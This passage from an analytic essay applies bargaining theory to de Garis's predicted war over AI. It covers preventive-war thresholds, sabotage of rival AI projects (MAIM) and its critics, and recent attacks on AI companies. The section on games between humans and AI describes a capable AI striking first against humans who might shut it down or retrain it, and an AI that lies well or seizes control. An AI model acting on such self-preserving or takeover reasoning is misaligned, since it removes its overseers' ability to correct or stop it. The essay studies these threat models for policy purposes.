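A smaller shift would be much less dangerous. If the Terrans' chance fell only to 0.3, the Cosmists could still let them have 0.4 afterwards, and the Terrans would gain nothing by attacking early. This fits Powell's condition, because the Terrans' chance would have fallen by 0.3, the same amount the two sides together would lose in a war. Peace is also more likely when a war would be more destructive. If each side expected to lose 0.3 in a war, perhaps because both had nuclear weapons, the Terrans could get only 0.3 by fighting today and up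 to 0.35 by waiting.

### How close the contest would be

In this example the Terrans won't attack at hopeless odds, because a war they expect to lose is worse than a bad peace. Their minimum chance of winning depends on how soon they expect the shift:

| Share of the total value that comes before the shift | Most the Terrans can get by waiting | They attack only if their chance of winning is above |
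|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 35 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.235 | 43.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.32 | 52 percent |
| 40 percent | 0.49 | 69 percent |

So the Terrans start a war only if they have at least about one chance in three of winning. When Kurzweil mentioned the Amish, he had in mind a war after the shift, but the odds against the Terrans would then be nineteen to one, and they would give in rather than fight. His claim that the war would be short may therefore be true only of wars that hardly ever happen.

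A close contest can still be short. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in one morning and won the war in six days. If a Terran government arrested every artilect researcher in a single night, the war might be over by morning. But Kurzweil claims that the technologically superior side would win quickly, and in this case that side would have lost.

The First World War is a less encouraging example for a first strike. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared that Russia would soon be too strong, but the war lasted more than four years and Germany lost. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks this promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't think the preventive motive caused the war on its own, since the Germans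 seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

The example also assumes that the Terrans value the harm a war would do them at a fifth of everything at stake. De Garis's Terrans believe that the human species is at stake, so almost any harm would look small by comparison. If they put the harm at only 0.02, and the Cosmists put theirs at 0.01, the Terrans would attack with any chance of winning above 8 percent. A war that began at those odds could easily be as one-sided as Kurzweil said. The short-war claim is therefore more plausible if the Terrans are fanatics than if they would rather live under a bad settlement than die.

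The Cosmists might also decide to strike first. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the Terrans' chance of winning is 0.6 if they attack first and 0.25 if the Cosmists do. With the original costs, the Terrans will attack unless they get at least 0.4, and the Cosmists will attack unless the Terrans accept 0.35 or less. No division satisfies both, even if no artilect is ever built. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. Even the leaders of July 1914, who had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, had all lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

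### Reasons to wait

The example treats the stake as fixed, but Kurzweil expects it to grow enormously. If artilects made the world ten times richer, 15 percent of it would be worth 1.5, far more than the 0.4 that the Terrans could get by fighting today. Even growth by a factor of 2.7 would be enough. People who expected to share in that wealth would have little reason to start a war. This is probably the best reply to de Garis's first-strike argument.

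A bargain between the Cosmists and the Terrans works only if the Terrans want what the artilects can provide and believe they will get it. Some Terrans mainly want humans to remain in charge, and no amount of wealth would compensate them for losing that. The Cosmists also can't make promises for machines they don't control, and de Garis's Terrans fear an artilect that makes no bargain more than they fear a hard bargain with the Cosmists.

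De Garis told Bayley that the decision is "binary", because people either build artilects or they don't. Fearon thinks governments can usually settle even a dispute that seems impossible to divide, by trading one issue for another or drawing lots. The two sides could agree to build machines up to some limit, to wait thirty years, or to let inspectors into every large data centre. Powell adds that even when a prize truly can't be divided, there are deals both sides would prefer to war, so the difficulty is again making the other side keep its word.

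A side can also make itself less threatening. In Fearon's model, a rising power may gain by limiting its new strength, since that can save it from attack. The Cosmists could do this by giving the Terrans a share of the computing power or a reliable way to shut the machines down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to a race between countries. It suggests better lie detection, so that leaders could show they meant to keep a treaty, and AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. It concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were confident that America would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but that it could be quite useful if they were merely worried.

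Regulation is another alternative to war, and de Garis's own scenario should make it easier. Fearon's argument assumes that no authority above the two sides can enforce an agreement, but de Garis expects a world government, which could license laboratories, inspect them and jail people who broke the rules. Terrans who controlled that government could ban artilects without killing anyone. De Garis would reply that a ban works only as well as it is enforced, and that some Cosmists would go underground. But a government's hunt for secret laboratories would be a far smaller conflict than a war that killed billions.

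If the two sides are competing for control of that government, though, neither can rely on it to enforce a deal. In that case, as in Powell's work on coups, a party that expects to lose power permanently may seize control while it still can.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States, the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union, even though it knew the Soviets would eventually build their own.

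### Sabotage instead of war

A country that fears a rival's AI project could damage it without trying to conquer the rival. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival got far enough ahead to dominate it. Each country would know this and so would hesitate to seek such a lead. The three authors call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

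The sabotage could begin with secret interference in a model's training, escalate to open cyberattacks, and end with the bombing of data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the main trigger is AI that designs its successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to tell each other in advance what they would attack and how, and to allow inspections, so that a frightened government has options short of war. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might otherwise choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

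The argument for MAIM is de Garis's first-strike argument with governments in place of Terrans. His scenario goes straight from scattered arson to a worldwide purge, while MAIM would add smaller attacks in between. MAIM is also much closer in time, since it concerns the AI companies that exist now.

Most of the critics' objections also apply to the Terrans. One is that the attacker may not notice in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a data centre but can't detect which program is running in it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks self-improving AI could go from the trigger to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts this takes months to years, which would leave time to act.

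De Garis expects the steady improvement of household robots to alarm people in time for them to act. But people who judged AI by the products they could buy would overlook the more powerful models that companies had not released. If the gap grew unnoticed, the Terrans would miss their chance to act early, and any war would come late, as Kurzweil described. The same lack of information can also lead to a premature attack on a project that was never close to succeeding.

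Finding a target is easier, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to be buried easily, and depend on a fragile supply of chips. Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues were not persuaded. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recalls their critique and holds that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that better security could make secret sabotage and cyberattacks useless and leave missiles as the only threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

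A Terran attack in 2026 could cripple the newest models, but copies of slightly older ones are on computers all over the world. Bombing a building also doesn't destroy what people have learned in it, so the purge would have to include anyone who could rebuild the machines. That may be why de Garis has the Terrans killing people by the million instead of destroying computers.

The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal for RAND. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it objects that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to continue would at least have to spend money on protection, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That may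 be true, but a frightened government would most want to attack a rival outright if that rival had revealed hostile intentions and was hard to sabotage.

Wildeford is another critic. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, the shift in power may be too small to be worth a war. Fearon himself seems to lean the same way. Rendall and colleagues report his 2025 argument that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that a mistaken fear of losing the deterrent could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

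*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making a country's AI industry resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack. In the worked example, this would lower the Terrans' chance of winning today. If that chance fell from 0.6 to 0.3, attacking would be worth only 0.1 to them, and they would do better to wait for even a poor settlement. The Cosmists would probably like this solution more than the Terrans would.

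### When the machines are the other side

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model a game between humanity and a capable AI with different goals. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans might attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one AI companies face over slowing down, so in the model the two sides fight even though both would prefer peace.

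Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, which would give each side something to lose by attacking. Such trade could also keep peace between enhanced and unenhanced people, who would already have the necessary rights.

Fearon's example of gunslingers suggests a limit to this. People usually cooperate in repeated dealings because they can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate. If one attack could eliminate the other side for good, a long history of profitable trade would not keep that side safe. For cooperation to last, the weaker side must also keep producing something the stronger side wants. That seems likely while AIs depend on human workers, but much less likely once robots can do all the same work, which is about when the Terrans would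 most need protection.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a more hopeful game, in which humans either trust an AI or strike it first. If the AI gains less from seizing control than from staying peaceful, the two sides can settle into either peace or war. War remains possible because an AI that expects an attack has more reason to attack. Fearon thinks two parties in that position should usually be able to negotiate peace, but negotiation would be less useful with an AI that lies well.

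### Violence against AI companies

De Garis expected attacks on the heads of AI companies and on their buildings before the war, and such attacks have begun on a small scale. *Wired* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat from someone who had been associated with an anti-AI activist group.

The most serious attack came at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to the Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). The firebomb set a gate on fire. Within an hour, the man was allegedly hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and telling guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.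 Nobody was hurt. Police say he carried kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction", in which he wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill.

Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the man was also charged with attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the man's hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is weak evidence of an organisation. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a court hearing in July revealed details about his mental health.

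*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the firebombing and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he had come to warn someone, and nobody was hurt or arrested. San Francisco police also responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), a *Futurism* article, reported that protestors had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers".

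The targets and methods of the attacks are much as de Garis predicted, and the document that police found expresses the Terrans' main fear almost exactly. He was also right that the attacks would start while machines were still getting smarter, but he expected household robots to cause the panic, and in 2026 the cause was mostly software.

But nobody has died in these attacks, and there is no sign of an army behind them. The main groups that warn about AI reject violence. The head of the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group, although he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. De Garis also expected extremists on both sides to turn violent, but these attacks all targeted companies that build AI or people who work for them.

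A few violent people are weak evidence of a coming war. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines and attacked mills. Some of them shot a mill owner dead. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The movement collapsed without a civil war, and the mills kept their machines. The Luddites had far more local support than people who have attacked AI companies seem to have.

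De Garis expected political parties to form before the assassinations started. By late 2026 some people had already turned to violence, but no major party had adopted the Terran programme. The people most afraid of AI were still mostly asking governments to regulate it.
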